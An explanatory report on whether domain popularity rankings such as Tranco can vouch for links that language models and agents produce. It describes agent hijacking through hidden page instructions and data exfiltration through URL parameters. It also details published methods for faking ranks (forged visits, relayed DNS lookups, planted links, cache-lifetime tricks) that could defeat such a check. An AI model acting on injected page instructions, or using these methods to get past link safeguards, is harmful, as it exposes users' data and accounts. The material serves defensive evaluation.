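# Domain popularity rankings as a trust signal for links from language models

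## Model-written links and the popularity lists that might vouch for them

A domain popularity ranking is a public list that orders internet domains by how much people appear to use them. Web researchers draw samples from these lists, and makers of security software use them as a rough guide to which sites they can leave alone. The lists might also be used to check links from language models. Chatbots write web addresses into their answers, and agents, which are models that act through tools such as a browser, open addresses without a person looking at them first. As a simple safeguard, a developer can download a list such as Tranco, a free ranking of a million domains, and have the software accept only links whose domains are on it. The lookup takes very little computation and doesn't require visiting the site. How much protection it gives depends on how much of an address a rank covers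 and on what the makers of the list counted.

### The parts of an address

In the made-up address `shop.example.co.uk/returns/form?order=5512`, everything before the first slash is the domain name. A browser looks that name up in the Domain Name System (DNS), which turns names people can read into the numerical addresses machines use. Martinho and Zejnilovic liken DNS to a phonebook in *Goodbye, Alexa. Hello, Cloudflare Radar Domain Rankings*.

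Domain names read from right to left. Anyone can buy a name directly under co.uk, though not co.uk itself, so the registrable domain in shop.example.co.uk is example.co.uk, just as example.com would be under .com. The word "shop" is a subdomain. The path, `/returns/form`, follows the slash and identifies a page on the site. The parameters follow the question mark and give the site extra information, in this case an order number.

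Different people can control different parts of a web address. *Indicator of Benignity* (Liu, Sun and colleagues, 2026), a study of false alarms at a large security vendor, explains that the owner of a registrable domain controls its subdomains by default but can delegate them to others. GitHub, the code-hosting company, lets any user build a website under a subdomain of github.io. Control can also differ between paths on the same domain, since many sites publish their users' pages under the main domain.

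A popularity list that ranks registrable domains gives every page under a domain the same rank. Two strangers with sites under github.io share a rank, and changing a link's path or parameters doesn't alter it. Some lists rank finer units, such as the full domain name, but none of those described below ranks single pages. The boundary of a registrable domain is a matter of convention. When Cloudflare launched its Radar ranking, it cut each name to its last two levels, or to three if the second level was one of a few common ones such as .com or .co. Japan also sells names under its cities, such as something.aisai.aichi.jp. Under the rule as Martinho and Zejnilovic describe it, every business registered there would be counted under the single entry aichi.jp.

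### Where links come from and how they do harm

An address can reach a chatbot's answer or an agent's browser by three routes. The model may compose it from memory, generating it piece by piece from patterns in its training data without checking whether the domain exists or who owns it. A search tool may return the address, which means a search engine has at least found a page there at some point. Or an agent may meet the link on a page, where whoever wrote the page chose the destination. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Warns Malicious Links Could Undermine Agentic AI* points out that an agent doing research or completing a purchase may come across dozens of links in one task. The agent decides about each of them without pausing as a person would before clicking.

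The harm also takes three forms. In one, the domain doesn't belong to the organization the user wants. For example, a user asks where to log in to a bank, and the model gives a plausible domain that the bank has never owned. That domain may be unregistered, or a fraudster may own it.

A link can also lead to a hostile page. Even if the domain is exactly what it appears to be, the page may collect passwords or install malware. If an agent reads the page, the text can also contain hidden instructions meant to take over the agent's behaviour.

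The remaining harm is a data leak through the URL (web address), which doesn't require a hostile page. OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026) explains that a browser opening a link sends the site the address it requested, and that websites commonly log those requests. If an attacker persuades an agent to load an image from a URL whose parameters contain the user's email address, the attacker can read the email address in the log as soon as the request arrives, even if the image doesn't exist.

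Of these harms, a popularity rank can help most with domains that belong to the wrong party, because a name that a model has just invented, or that a fraudster bought last week, has had little time to attract visitors. It helps against hostile pages only if attackers mostly use obscure domains. It protects against data leaks indirectly, by blocking links to unranked domains that would receive the data, because the rank does not cover the parts of the address that contain the private data. Even that protection is incomplete. AI News reports that OpenAI considers a list of well-known sites insufficient because many reputable sites redirect visitors elsewhere.

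### What the list makers count

No one can observe all use of the internet, so every list maker counts something narrower. The oldest method counts visits in browsers. Alexa, an Amazon subsidiary that for years published the best-known list, collected visits from people who had installed a browser extension, and added data from sites that paid to carry its tracking script. Alexa claimed a panel of millions, but Tranco's *Methodology* gives a lower figure. It reports that a crawl of the available Chrome and Firefox extensions found only Alexa's own as a source of traffic data, with about 570,000 users on Chrome and at most a million across both browsers. Alexa itself warned that ranks worse than 100,000 were not statistically meaningful, and those ranks make up nine tenths of a list of a million sites.

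The Chrome User Experience Report, or CrUX, is the main surviving list of this kind. According to Google's *CrUX methodology*, it counts visits only from people who have turned on usage statistics, synchronise their browsing history without a separate passphrase, and use Chrome on a desktop computer or on Android. It does not count visits from Chrome on iPhones. Google ranks origins, meaning full domain names together with the protocol, by total page visits. It leaves out any origin below an undisclosed minimum number of visitors, and any whose home page tells search engines not to index it. A legitimate service with such a home page will therefore be missing however many people use it. Google (2026) counted 18,257,384 origins in the data for March 2026. It publishes their ranks only in buckets, such as the top 1,000, the top 5,000 and the top 10,000.

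Browsing data is sensitive, and Le Pochat, Fernandez and colleagues, in *Evaluating design decisions and bias resistance for passive DNS-based domain rankings*, describe how privacy problems have led list makers towards DNS lookups instead. Most devices send their lookups to a resolver, a server that finds the answers for many users at once. The operator of a large resolver can see which names people ask for without seeing what they read. Records of such lookups go by the name of passive DNS, and four of the lists rest on them:

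- Cisco's Umbrella list counts the distinct internet addresses (IP addresses) that look up a name through the company's resolvers, which by its own account handle over 100 billion requests a day from 65 million users.
- Cloudflare's Radar list uses the company's public resolver, 1.1.1.1. Machine-learning models estimate the relative size of the population that looks up each domain, because Cloudflare does not keep data that would identify individual users.
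- Farsight, now part of the security company DomainTools, collects lookups one step further up, where the resolvers of participating organisations pass on the questions that they cannot answer from their own stored copies.
- SecRank treats each IP address as a voter. Xie, Tang and colleagues (2022), in *Building an Open, Robust, and Stable Voting-Based Domain Top List*, work out every address's preferences from its lookups and then combine the votes, so that both the number of users and the intensity of use affect the result.

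A list made from lookups is an odd measure of trust because it mixes websites that people choose to visit with names that devices look up in the background for software updates, advertising and file delivery. Le Pochat and colleagues observe that a software-update domain that each machine contacts once a day can rank as high as a news site that the same number of people open many times. Umbrella's list also contains names that cannot work, such as the misspelling google.conm, because enough people or machines looked them up.

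Majestic, a company that sells data about links, uses a crawler to record which sites link to which. It ranks a million sites by the number of subnets (blocks of 256 neighbouring IP addresses) found linking to them in the previous 120 days, so a thousand links from one server count no more than one. This is closer to a measure of reputation than a count of lookups is, since somebody had to place each link, but because Majestic doesn't count visits, a site can rank without having any.

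Set side by side, the current lists differ in nearly every respect that matters to a check on links.

| List | What it counts | Unit ranked | Length | Data period |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CrUX | Page visits by opted-in Chrome users | Origin | About 18 million, in buckets | 30 days |
| Umbrella | IP addresses looking up a name | Any domain name | 1 million | 2 days |
| Radar | Estimated users looking up a domain | Registrable domain | 1 million, in buckets | 7 days |
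| Farsight | Lookups passed on by organisations' resolvers | Registrable domain | 1 million | Updated daily |
| SecRank | Votes of IP addresses | Any domain name | 1 million | 1 day |
| Majestic | Subnets with a linking site | Mostly registrable domains | 1 million | 120 days |
| Tranco | Scores from five other lists | Registrable domain by default | 1 million in the standard file | 30 days |

A short data period lets a brief burst of traffic put a domain on the list, while a long one delays the entry of new, legitimate sites. Some lists group domains into buckets because a handful of sites draw most of the traffic, and the differences between neighbours far down the list are too small to support an exact order.

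### How Tranco combines them

Tranco combines other rankings and collects no traffic data of its own. Le Pochat, Van Goethem and colleagues (2018) introduced it in *TRANCO* after finding that the four main free rankings of the time disagreed widely and that outsiders could push domains onto them. The service's home page (Le Pochat, Van Goethem and colleagues, *Tranco*) lists its sources as Umbrella, Majestic, Farsight, CrUX and Radar. The page also mentions "all four rankings", but the settings for the default list of 24 March 2025 include all five (Tranco, 2025). Tranco added Farsight in May 2022, then CrUX and Radar in August 2023, when Alexa dropped out.

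The default formula is short. Write r(l, t) for the rank of a domain on source list l on day t. Then

score = Σ (over the 5 lists) Σ (over the last 30 days) 1 / r(l, t)

and a list that omits the domain on some day adds zero for that day. Tranco sorts domains by this score. Its own description is of averaging over lists and days, which produces the same order, since it divides every sum by the same number. Where a source gives only buckets, Tranco assigns every domain in the bucket the geometric mean of its two boundaries: a site somewhere between 10,000 and 50,000 on CrUX counts as if it stood at about 22,400. The default list takes the first million entries from each source, keeps registrable domains only, and publishes the top million of the result.

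Scoring by 1/r is known as the Dowdall rule, after a voting system used in Nauru's parliamentary elections. Tranco uses it because web traffic falls off with rank in roughly that way. The rule very strongly rewards a high place on one list. A domain at rank 200,000 on a single list for all 30 days scores 30/200,000, or 0.00015. A domain in last place, at 1,000,000, on all five lists for those 30 days scores 150/1,000,000, which is also 0.00015. Similarly, one day at rank 1,000 scores the same as 30 days at rank 30,000. A place on Tranco therefore does not prove that several sources agree about a domain, or that it has been in use for a month.

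Vendors disagree about combining popularity rankings. DomainTools' *Mirror, Mirror, on the Wall, Who’s the Fairest (website) of Them all?* (2024) defends the practice, arguing that a domain that ranks highly under several sampling methods is probably popular. In *No Ranking List Is Perfect*, a report from the security company Infoblox, Burton and da Rocha call it ill-advised. They compare it to merging different bookshops' bestseller lists to find the world's most-read books. Each shop has its own customers and none records library loans, so the merged list still omits those loans. Infoblox has its own ranking method to promote, but university researchers Xie and colleagues make a similar criticism, that a Tranco rank has no clear interpretation because each source defines popularity differently.

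The argument from agreement is weaker because Tranco does not, by default, require a domain to appear on several lists. It offers optional filters that remove domains found on only one or a few lists, or on only a few days. Burton and da Rocha describe removing short-lived domains as a regular step, but the settings of the March 2025 default list show only one filter, which restricts the list to registrable domains. A developer who wants confirmation from several sources has to configure a custom list.

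### From research sample to allowlist

Popularity lists were first used for other purposes. Alexa sold audience statistics to website owners, and from December 2008 it offered its list of the top million sites as a free daily file. Researchers used the file as a sample of websites that people visit, and security companies used such lists to help keep their products from blocking sites that customers needed.

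According to DomainTools, a domain that ranks high on Alexa must be popular, even if the engineer has never heard of it. The engineer should think twice before blocking it, because blocking a popular domain may bring a flood of complaints. This is a reason to avoid mistaken blocks, but it doesn't show that the site is safe. Analysts nevertheless assumed that a very popular domain was less likely to host malicious content, according to Burton and da Rocha. They used Alexa's list of the top million domains to decide what firewalls should never block, to judge suspicious events on a network, to train software that detects malicious domains, and to flag traffic to any domain missing from the list.

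Real products adopted the practice. Le Pochat and colleagues reported in 2018 that Quad9, a DNS service that refuses to look up harmful domains, exempted every domain on Majestic's list. Xie and colleagues mention that DNSthingy, another service, exempted Alexa's top 10,000. Academics did the same in their experiments. In the 2018 survey of papers from four leading security conferences, 133 relied on Alexa, and 19 of those treated its entries as harmless. Eleven of the 19 used all million entries, including the nine tenths that Alexa considered statistically meaningless.

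Amazon announced on 8 December 2021 that it would close Alexa's web ranking, then the standard list, and Alexa's *End of Service Notice* gives 1 May 2022 as the day the site retired. Xie and Li (2024) record in *Crawling to the Top* that the ranking file kept updating into 2023. By February 2024 it was no longer accessible. Cloudflare presented Radar as a replacement, and DomainTools built a private ranking by applying Tranco's method to four sources. Much of the security industry moved to Tranco, which Liu and colleagues describe as the new de facto allowlist, although Tranco's creators had criticised Alexa's list and warned in 2018 that exempting popular domains was "particularly dangerous".

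Liu and colleagues also show how a large vendor uses such a list. Its detectors flag about 1.6 million new malicious domains a day for the firewalls of more than 65,000 organisations. Before an alert takes effect, the system checks the domain against an allowlist, which includes every domain that has appeared consistently in Tranco's top million over the past 30 days. The vendor adds the million domains most common in its customers' traffic, known hosting and delivery services, and a small set chosen by staff. Some detectors can still raise an alert on an allowlisted domain, for instance when an attacker has broken into the website.

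Checking model-written links against a popularity list would differ from how the vendor uses the list. The vendor's detector has already examined the domain, and the list serves to overrule a suspicion that may be mistaken. A domain missing from the list is blocked only if a detector has flagged it, so the millions of small sites that no list includes stay accessible. If the list were the only check, no detector would catch a harmful domain that ranks well, and absence from the list would become a reason to refuse a link.

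### The popularity rule

The popularity rule accepts a link if its registrable domain ranks at or above a chosen cut-off, k, on the current edition of a chosen popularity list. If the domain ranks below k or is absent from the list, the rule blocks the link or warns the user. With Tranco's standard file and k set to 1,000,000, the rule only checks whether the domain is on the list.

The developer must choose more than the number k. On a list with buckets, the cut-off must fall at the edge of a bucket, so Radar allows 500,000 or 1,000,000 but nothing in between. CrUX and Umbrella rank full names, so the developer must decide whether a link to a subdomain needs its own entry or can rely on the parent domain's rank. A rule might also require the domain to have been on the list for some time, as the vendor's 30-day condition does.

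Such a rule can make two kinds of error. A false accept is a harmful link that the rule lets through, whichever of the three harms it involves. Examples are a fraudster's domain that has climbed the list and a password-stealing page on a famous hosting service. A false reject is a legitimate link that the rule blocks or warns about, such as a village school's website. Such sites are common enough that Chiba, Nakano and Koide (2024), in *DomainHarvester*, set out to collect trustworthy domains that few people visit. Raising k admits more of the list, which may reduce false rejects but can never reduce false accepts, so no change to the cut-off can reduce both.

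The share of blocked links that are legitimate depends on how rare harmful links are. If an agent meets 1,000 links, of which 10 are harmful, a rule that stops all 10 but also rejects a fifth of the legitimate ones would block 208 links, 198 of them legitimate. A user who saw a warning for each blocked link would be right to ignore about 95% of the warnings, and an agent that obeyed every block would lose access to a fifth of the legitimate pages its task required.

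## Experiments that raise a domain's rank artificially

List makers estimate a domain's use from reports of page visits, DNS lookups and links, which an outsider can often fake. This weakens the popularity rule where it looks most useful, against a domain that a fraudster bought last week and few people have visited. From 2018 onwards, several research teams registered domains that nobody used and tried to get them ranked. They used a handful of harmless sites, and one team stopped once it reached the top 100,000, so an attacker without these limits could probably have gone further.

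### Forged visits

Alexa's list has closed, but attacks on it show how little traffic an unknown site needed to be ranked. In 2018 Le Pochat and colleagues created 1,152 fake users of Alexa's browser extension, all from one IP address, and had each report visits to a test domain. About a fifth of the attempts produced a rank. A single reported visit could put a domain in the top million, and the team estimated that 1,000 would bring it to about rank 10,000. One of the ranked domains did not exist. The fake ranks appeared a day after the visits and lasted one day, because Alexa was using only one day of data at the time.

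Rweyemamu, Lauinger and colleagues (2019), in *Getting Under Alexa's Umbrella*, varied the parts of the attack one at a time. Raising the number of pages visited from 21 to 41 only moved a test domain from about rank 263,000 to 241,000. Adding users had a much larger effect. One fake user produced a weekday rank of about 448,000, and seven produced 88,000. Those seven users needed a total of 217 visits a day, which took the team's script an hour or two. According to the team, one person could reach about rank 500,000 by hand by installing the toolbar and opening 15 to 30 pages of a site each day.

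Alexa also sold a service called Certify, for about $20 a month, which counted visits through a script on the customer's own site. Le Pochat's team forged these visits too, and kept a test site in the top 100,000 on 48 of 52 days. Alexa reported the forged visits to them as "100.0% real traffic". Xie and colleagues later showed that one IP address was enough to forge the visits, and estimated that reaching a rank near 2,000 would take about 360,000 requests. When Xie and Li used the method in 2022, the best rank they reached was 2,968.

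Quantcast, which ranked sites by their American visitors until 2020, relied partly on a similar script. Le Pochat's team faked visits from 400 users a day, and Quantcast's dashboard reported an audience of 6,697 people for the test site. The site never appeared on the list, although the team kept up the visits for more than a month. The rank usually quoted for this attack, about 367,000, is the one the site would have had with that audience if Quantcast had ranked it.

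None of these teams tried to manipulate CrUX, the main surviving list based on visits, so their results don't show how hard that would be. Google counts only Chrome users who synchronise their browsing history, so an attacker would presumably need a supply of convincing Google accounts, which seems harder than manipulating Alexa's ranking.

### Forged lookups

A name's rank in Cisco's Umbrella list depends on how many IP addresses look it up, so an attacker needs to use many addresses or appear to. Le Pochat's team rented addresses from a cloud company, where 10,000 different ones cost less than a dollar if the customer was willing to wait. Umbrella did not filter out names that had no working site. One set of lookups could also rank 12 subdomains at once.

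Rweyemamu's team looked up a test domain twice a day from each of 12,000 unused addresses at their own university. The domain ranked 123,344th on Umbrella's list on a Thursday and 71,978th the following Sunday. The team's traffic was the same on both days, but other traffic drops at weekends. According to the paper, it takes 24,000 lookups to reach Umbrella's top 100,000, but in the five days of results it reports, the domain ranked that high only on the Saturday and Sunday.

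Xie's team avoided needing addresses of their own by sending lookups through 20,000 relays, which are computers that accept lookups from anybody and pass them on. Each relay looks like a separate user to the list maker. This method kept two domains in Umbrella's top 10,000 every day of the test. In a later two-week experiment, Xie and Li forged sender addresses within their own university's network and held test domains between ranks 8,325 and 9,683.

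Xu and colleagues (2024) also used relays and, according to the 2026 study by Le Pochat and colleagues, succeeded against Umbrella, SecRank and Farsight. The Farsight result is the most surprising, because the company does not disclose which resolvers supply its data. Xu's team didn't need to know, since some of those resolvers evidently receive lookups from public relays. Even when a resolver serves only one organisation, an outsider can send it lookups that appear to come from an employee's computer if the organisation's network fails to check where incoming traffic comes from.

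### Planted links

Majestic was the hardest list to manipulate because its ranks depend on links from websites in many parts of the internet. Le Pochat's team bought $500 worth of links over two and a half months. Their domain entered the list and stayed there for more than two months after they stopped buying, because Majestic keeps counting a link for up to 120 days.

They also found a free method, which uses websites, many of them wikis, that copy part of the address a visitor requests into a link on the page. Anyone can therefore write an address that makes such a page appear to link to a site of their choice. Finding enough of these pages took a lot of work. Xie and Li collected more of them and improved on the earlier team's best rank, but still chose to test Majestic only at the top-million level.

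The main results show how widely the lists differed in the effort they demanded:

| List | What the researchers forged | Scale of the attack | Best rank | Year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alexa | Visits reported by the extension | 12 visits | 370,461 | 2018 |
| Alexa | Visits reported by the extension | 7 fake users, 217 visits a day | About 61,000 | 2018 |
| Alexa | Visits reported by the Certify script | Up to 16,000 requests a day | 28,798 | 2018 |
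| Quantcast | Visits reported by a script | 400 fake users a day | Not listed (367,000 in theory) | 2018 |
| Umbrella | Lookups | About 1,000 addresses | About 200,000 | 2018 |
| Umbrella | Lookups | 12,000 addresses, 2 lookups each | 71,978 | 2018 |
| Umbrella | Lookups | 20,000 addresses, 5 lookups each | 2,859 | 2021 |
| SecRank | Lookups | 20,000 addresses, 5 lookups each | 29,486 | 2021 |
| Majestic | Links | $500 of bought links, or 1,041 reflecting pages | About 500,000 | 2018 |
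| Majestic | Links | 1,642 reflecting pages | 148,983 | 2022 |

Researchers have therefore manipulated three of Tranco's five sources: Umbrella, Majestic and Farsight. These teams did not test the other two, CrUX and Radar.

### SecRank's defence by voting

The two 2021 results in the table come from the same experiment, in which Xie's team sent identical traffic to Umbrella and to the DNS provider whose records SecRank uses. The team had designed SecRank to resist forged lookups.

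The method treats each IP address as a voter. It records how many times the address looked up each domain and in how many ten-minute intervals of the day it did so. It puts the number of lookups on a logarithmic scale, so the thousandth lookup adds much less than the tenth. It then combines the two figures to rank the domains for each address, and gives the first domain 1,000 points, the second 999, and so on down to the thousandth.

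The method then gives more weight to addresses that look up many different domains and send many lookups in total, on the assumption that more people share them, so an address that an attacker uses to look up only one domain carries little weight. In the team's simulations, an attacker needed 45 addresses to enter the top million without this weighting. Weighting raised the number to 495, unless the attacker also sent thousands of lookups for unrelated domains from each address.

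An attacker with enough resources could exploit the weighting. With 100 addresses, each carrying the greatest possible weight, a domain could reach about rank 150,000, compared with 300,000 if all votes counted equally. The team accepted this risk because each address would need millions of lookups to gain that much weight, whereas without weighting even the attack that needs the fewest resources works well.

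They also tried the Dowdall rule, the 1/rank scoring that Tranco applies to whole lists. It was much easier to manipulate, since an attacker who controls an address can rank the target domain first for that address. The result doesn't transfer directly to Tranco, which combines lists rather than rankings from individual addresses, but a single very high placement has an outsized effect in Tranco too.

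In the live test, SecRank's voting method limited the test domain's best fake rank to 29,486, about ten times worse than the 2,859 it reached on Umbrella. A popularity rule with a cut-off of 10,000 would have accepted the domain on Umbrella's ranking and rejected it on SecRank's. With a cut-off of 100,000 or a million, the rule would have accepted it on both.

### Cached lookups and the best possible fake rank

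The 2026 study by Le Pochat and colleagues examines a problem that affects only lists, such as Farsight's, that rely on sensors beyond the resolvers. These sensors record only the lookups that a resolver cannot answer from its cache of stored answers. The domain's owner chooses how long a resolver may keep an answer, from a second to days.

Suppose people behind one resolver look up a shop's domain continuously. If the resolver caches each answer for five minutes, the sensor records 288 lookups in a day. If it caches each answer for an hour, the sensor records only 24, although the shop is just as popular. A list maker can correct for this by multiplying the number of lookups by the cache lifetime in seconds. The shop then scores 86,400, the number of seconds in a day, in both cases.

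Without that correction, an attacker can set a cache lifetime of one second and send one forged lookup every second. The sensor then records 86,400 lookups a day, 300 times as many as for the shop with the five-minute lifetime. With the correction, both domains score 86,400. The weighting in effect limits what a domain can gain from a single sensor in a day, while a domain with real users gains at many sensors.

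To estimate how much this matters, Le Pochat's team built their own rankings from lookups collected in 2023 at European companies, public bodies and universities. They calculated the score an attacker would get from one forged lookup per cache period at one sensor, then found where it would fall among the scores of real domains.

| Ranking | Best rank without weighting | Best rank with weighting |
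|---|---|---|
| Registrable domains classed as websites | 203 | 145,544 |
| All registrable domains | 968 | 505,724 |
| All domain names | 1,404 | 894,625 |

The attacker does best on the list of websites, which leaves out much of the competition, including the DNS servers that dominate the top of the other two lists.

These ranks are theoretical, because the team sent no forged lookups. The calculation assumes that an attacker can already reach a sensor, and the result depends on how much genuine traffic the feed contains, which ranged from 0.3 to 1.4 billion lookups a day during the study. However, the calculation allows for only one sensor and one name, so an attacker who reached several sensors, or spread the lookups over subdomains with separate cache periods, could rank higher.

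Weighting makes the attack less effective but reduces the number of lookups it needs. On a weighted list, the attacker can set the cache lifetime to a day and get the same score with one lookup per sensor instead of 86,400. The team suggests limiting long lifetimes or using their square root or logarithm, so that they count for less. Even with full weighting, all three theoretical ranks are inside the top million. A rule with that cut-off would accept the domain in every case, whereas a cut-off of 100,000 would reject it on any of the weighted lists.

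Umbrella doesn't seem to have this weakness, because Cisco sees lookups as they arrive from users. When Rweyemamu's team raised a test domain's cache lifetime from three hours to twelve, the domain's rank barely changed.

### The price of a place on Tranco

Tranco's creators hoped to make manipulation harder by combining several lists over 30 days. Its formula, which adds up 1/rank for every list and day, makes it possible to work out how much harder. Assume five source lists with exact ranks, and a legitimate domain that stands steadily at 100,000 on all of them. Over 30 days it scores

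5 × 30 × 1/100,000 = 0.0015

An attacker who can manipulate only one list can match this score by holding rank 20,000 there for 30 days (30/20,000 = 0.0015), or about rank 667 for one day. In general, matching a domain that stays at rank R on all five lists all month takes rank R/5 on one list for the whole month, or R/150 for one day.

Aggregation therefore helps most against short attacks. Against a patient attacker, it helps by a factor of five in rank. Traffic is roughly inversely proportional to rank, so a rank five times better requires about five times as much forged traffic. The attacker can direct all of that traffic at whichever list is easiest to manipulate, so including a resistant source gives little protection if another source is vulnerable.

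When Le Pochat and colleagues introduced Tranco with four source lists, they calculated the rank a domain needed on one of those lists to enter the edition of 31 October 2018. To enter the top million, it needed rank 11,091 for one day or 332,778 for 30 days. To enter the top 100,000, it needed rank 982 for one day or 29,479 for 30 days. The paper's conclusion mentions only the more reassuring single-day case, in which a place in one list's top 1,000 yields a combined rank of just 100,000. A domain that held rank 1,000 on one list for 30 days would match a domain steadily at rank 4,000 on all four lists.

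The live experiments came close to what a patient attacker would need. In their top-10,000 test on Umbrella, Xie and Li obtained a median rank of 9,127. A domain that held that rank for the two weeks of the test would score 14/9,127, or about 0.0015, as much as the legitimate domain in the example. The best Umbrella rank that Xie's team reached was 2,859, and one day at that rank would score as much as a month at about 429,000 on all five lists. With a cut-off of a million, such an attacker might not have to wait at all.

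Tranco's 30-day window also prolongs the effect of manipulation. A fake rank on Alexa disappeared the day after the visits stopped, but a high rank on one of Tranco's source lists for a single day affects the domain's Tranco rank for a month. Someone who needed a trusted domain for a short fraud could manipulate a source list once and use the result for weeks.

Tranco can optionally filter out domains found on only one list. An attacker would then have to get the domain onto a second list, but any rank there would be enough, and the lower ranks are the easiest to reach. In 2018, a single lookup from each of 2,000 addresses was enough to get a domain onto the Umbrella list. Requiring domains to appear on CrUX might be more of an obstacle, since none of these experiments tried to manipulate that list.

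### Evidence of manipulation in practice

People paid online services for fake ranks. Rweyemamu's team found several services selling an "Alexa rank boost", some in business for more than six years. A rank of 100,000 cost about $40 a month, and the best rank on offer, 1,000, cost $3,300. One seller told customers that it sent data straight to Alexa, so their sites would get no extra traffic. Xie's team later found similar prices, from $40 for a place on the list to about $4,000 for the top 10,000.

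The customers' comments suggest that they wanted to earn money from advertising or sell their websites. One said a site had sold for three times the previous price. None of the studies identifies a criminal who raised a domain's rank to get past a security check. The services they describe all sold ranks on Alexa, which no longer exists. How often anyone manipulates Umbrella or Tranco is unknown.

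Such cases would be hard to count because a list shows only the ranks, not the traffic behind them. Even the list makers may struggle to tell fake popularity from real. Le Pochat's team noticed a site in Alexa's top 100 that the extension hardly ever recorded, as they would expect if someone had forged visits to the Certify script. But the site had mainly mobile visitors, whom the extension could not see. Rweyemamu's team knew of no proven way for users of a list to detect manipulation.

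It is also unclear how much list makers now filter. When Le Pochat's team reported their attacks in 2018, Alexa and Majestic defended their rankings, Cisco closed the report without comment and Quantcast did not reply. None of them removed the test domains. Alexa became slightly harder to fool that summer because fake users also had to visit some other sites, but Rweyemamu's team could not tell whether this was a response to the report. Forged lookups still worked on Umbrella in 2021 and 2022. Filtering may have become stricter since then, and these experiments don't show what Cloudflare or Google would catch.

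Fraudsters may have had little need for fake ranks, because they can put a page on a popular hosting service that already has a good rank or buy an expired domain that is still on a list. But Le Pochat's team warned in 2018 that attackers would take more interest in manipulating rankings where security products exempted ranked domains. If widely used agents opened any link whose domain was on the Tranco list, a $40 boost would be enough to get an attacker's links past all of them.

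## Measurements of how far the lists change and disagree

A site's rank can also change without any tampering. Traffic rises and falls, list makers change their methods, and a few visits can move a low-ranked site by tens of thousands of places. So the popularity rule may accept a link to an honest site on Friday and block the same link on Sunday. Much of the evidence on how often this happens dates from 2018 and 2019, when Alexa was still running and Tranco used different sources than it does now.

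### Daily turnover

*A Long Way to the Top* (Scheitle, Hohlfeld and colleagues, 2018) compared daily copies of three lists from June 2017 to April 2018 and counted the domains that dropped off each day. *Evaluating the Long-term Effects of Parameters* (Le Pochat, Van Goethem and Joosen, 2019) did the same for a year of Tranco lists.

| List | Daily turnover, top 1,000 | Daily turnover, top million |
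|---|---|---|
| Majestic | 0.5% | 0.6% |
| Tranco | Usually under 1% | About 0.6% |
| Alexa, until late January 2018 | 0.6% | 2.1% |
| Umbrella | 4.4% | 10% |
| Alexa, from late January 2018 | 7.7% | 48% |

According to Tajalizadehkhoob, one of Tranco's creators, turnover in Alexa's top million rose 23-fold because on 30 January 2018 Alexa stopped averaging over a month of data, without announcing the change.

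Scheitle's team found that only 20% to 33% of the domains joining a list each day were new to it, while the rest had been on it before. Even so, 7.3 million different names appeared on Umbrella's list over a year, compared with 1.7 million on Majestic's. If an agent using Umbrella kept every name it had accepted, its allowlist could grow to seven times the intended size.

The opposite mistake is to install a list and never update it. Over one year, 33% of the domains in Tranco's top million were replaced, so a year-old copy would lack a third of the domains on the current list. In the top 10,000, 17% were replaced.

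List providers also make errors. On 25 June 2018, Majestic published 445,000 domains instead of a million. A popularity rule using that file would have blocked more than half of the domains it had accepted the day before. Tranco's averaging reduced the effect of such errors.

*Exploring the Ecosystem of DNS HTTPS Resource Records* (Dong, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) provides more recent figures, based on daily downloads of Tranco. In the 85 days before CrUX and Radar replaced Alexa as sources, 634,810 domains stayed on the list every day. After the change, from August 2023 to March 2024, 684,292 did, even though this period was much longer. The new sources therefore seem to have made Tranco more stable, but almost a third of each day's list still consisted of domains that were missing on some other day in the same period.

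### Weekdays and weekends

Part of the turnover follows the working week. Rweyemamu, Lauinger and colleagues (2019), in *Clustering and the Weekend Effect*, found that Alexa and Umbrella lost business sites at weekends and gained games and entertainment sites. Most of the weekday domains came back after the weekend. Scheitle's team found that about 35% of domains in Alexa's top million, and over 15% in Umbrella's, had weekday and weekend rank ranges that did not overlap.

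Unusable names also take up more of the places on Umbrella's list at weekends. The list contained 18 names ending in "localhost", a label that computers use for themselves, on an average Wednesday and 7,852 on an average Sunday. Majestic showed no weekly pattern, since links don't depend on the day of the week, and Tranco's 30-day average largely removed the weekly variation.

### Why low ranks carry little information

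Suppose that traffic is inversely proportional to rank, as Tranco's formula assumes, and that the busiest domain receives 10 million lookups a day. The domain at rank 1,000 then receives 10,000 lookups, and the domain at rank 1,000,000 receives 10. One extra lookup makes no difference at rank 1,000, but at rank 1,000,000 it raises a domain by about 91,000 places, to rank 909,000 (10,000,000/11). Chance alone can move a domain further, because a site that averages 10 lookups a day will often get as few as 7 or as many as 13, which correspond to ranks of about 1,430,000 and 769,000.

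Real data show the same problem. In *Evaluating the impact of design decisions on passive DNS-based domain rankings* (2024), Le Pochat, Fernandez and colleagues had access to the lookup counts behind their European rankings. From about rank 1,000 onwards, neighbouring domains had nearly equal counts, and sometimes identical ones. The correlation between the order of domains on consecutive days was also often close to zero or even negative, where 1 means the order stayed the same and 0 means the two orders were unrelated.

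Alexa and Umbrella both appear to have sorted tied domains alphabetically. Rweyemamu's team looked for alphabetical runs of more than 42 domains, which rarely occur by chance. Such runs made up 54% of Alexa's list and 91% of Umbrella's, and the longest, on Alexa, contained about 87,000 domains. The millionth place usually falls inside a run, so whether a domain makes the list can depend on the first letters of its name.

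### A site near the cut-off

Scheitle's team tracked one such borderline site, puresight.com. Its Umbrella rank varied from 593,773 to 999,694, with a median of 885,269. Its lowest rank was 306 places from the end of the list, and it probably fell off on other days.

In the example where the busiest domain gets 10 million lookups, the site would be at the bottom of the list on a Friday when it got 10 lookups. An agent that applied the popularity rule with a cut-off of one million would open a link to it. If the site got nine lookups on Saturday, its rank would fall to about 1,110,000 and the agent would block the link, although the page and its owner were the same.

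On Sunday the site is back to 10 lookups, but that may not keep it on the list. About 91,000 domains have exactly 10 lookups, and they fill the last places in alphabetical order. If 40,000 leisure sites overtake them at the weekend, the last 40,000 names in the group drop off the list, probably including this site, which begins with "pu", even though it has lost no traffic.

The position of puresight.com would be more consistent in Tranco, but it would depend on how many source lists included the site. In October 2018, a site needed a score of about 90 millionths to make the top million. At its median ranks, puresight.com would get 34 millionths from Umbrella, 40 from Majestic and 59 from Alexa. The total of 133 is enough, but without Alexa the site would have 74 and the rule would block it. This is a rough estimate, since the ranks come from the months before the October edition.

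### Agreement between lists and with real traffic

The choice of list can matter as much as the cut-off. Scheitle's team reduced all entries to registrable domains and found that Alexa and Majestic had 285,000 in common. A developer who switched from one to the other and kept the cut-off at a million would have lost about 70% of the accepted domains and gained a similar number of new ones. Only 99,000 domains were on Alexa, Majestic and Umbrella. Tajalizadehkhoob reports that these three lists and Quantcast contained about 2.82 million sites in total, of which about 70,000, or 2.5%, were on all four.

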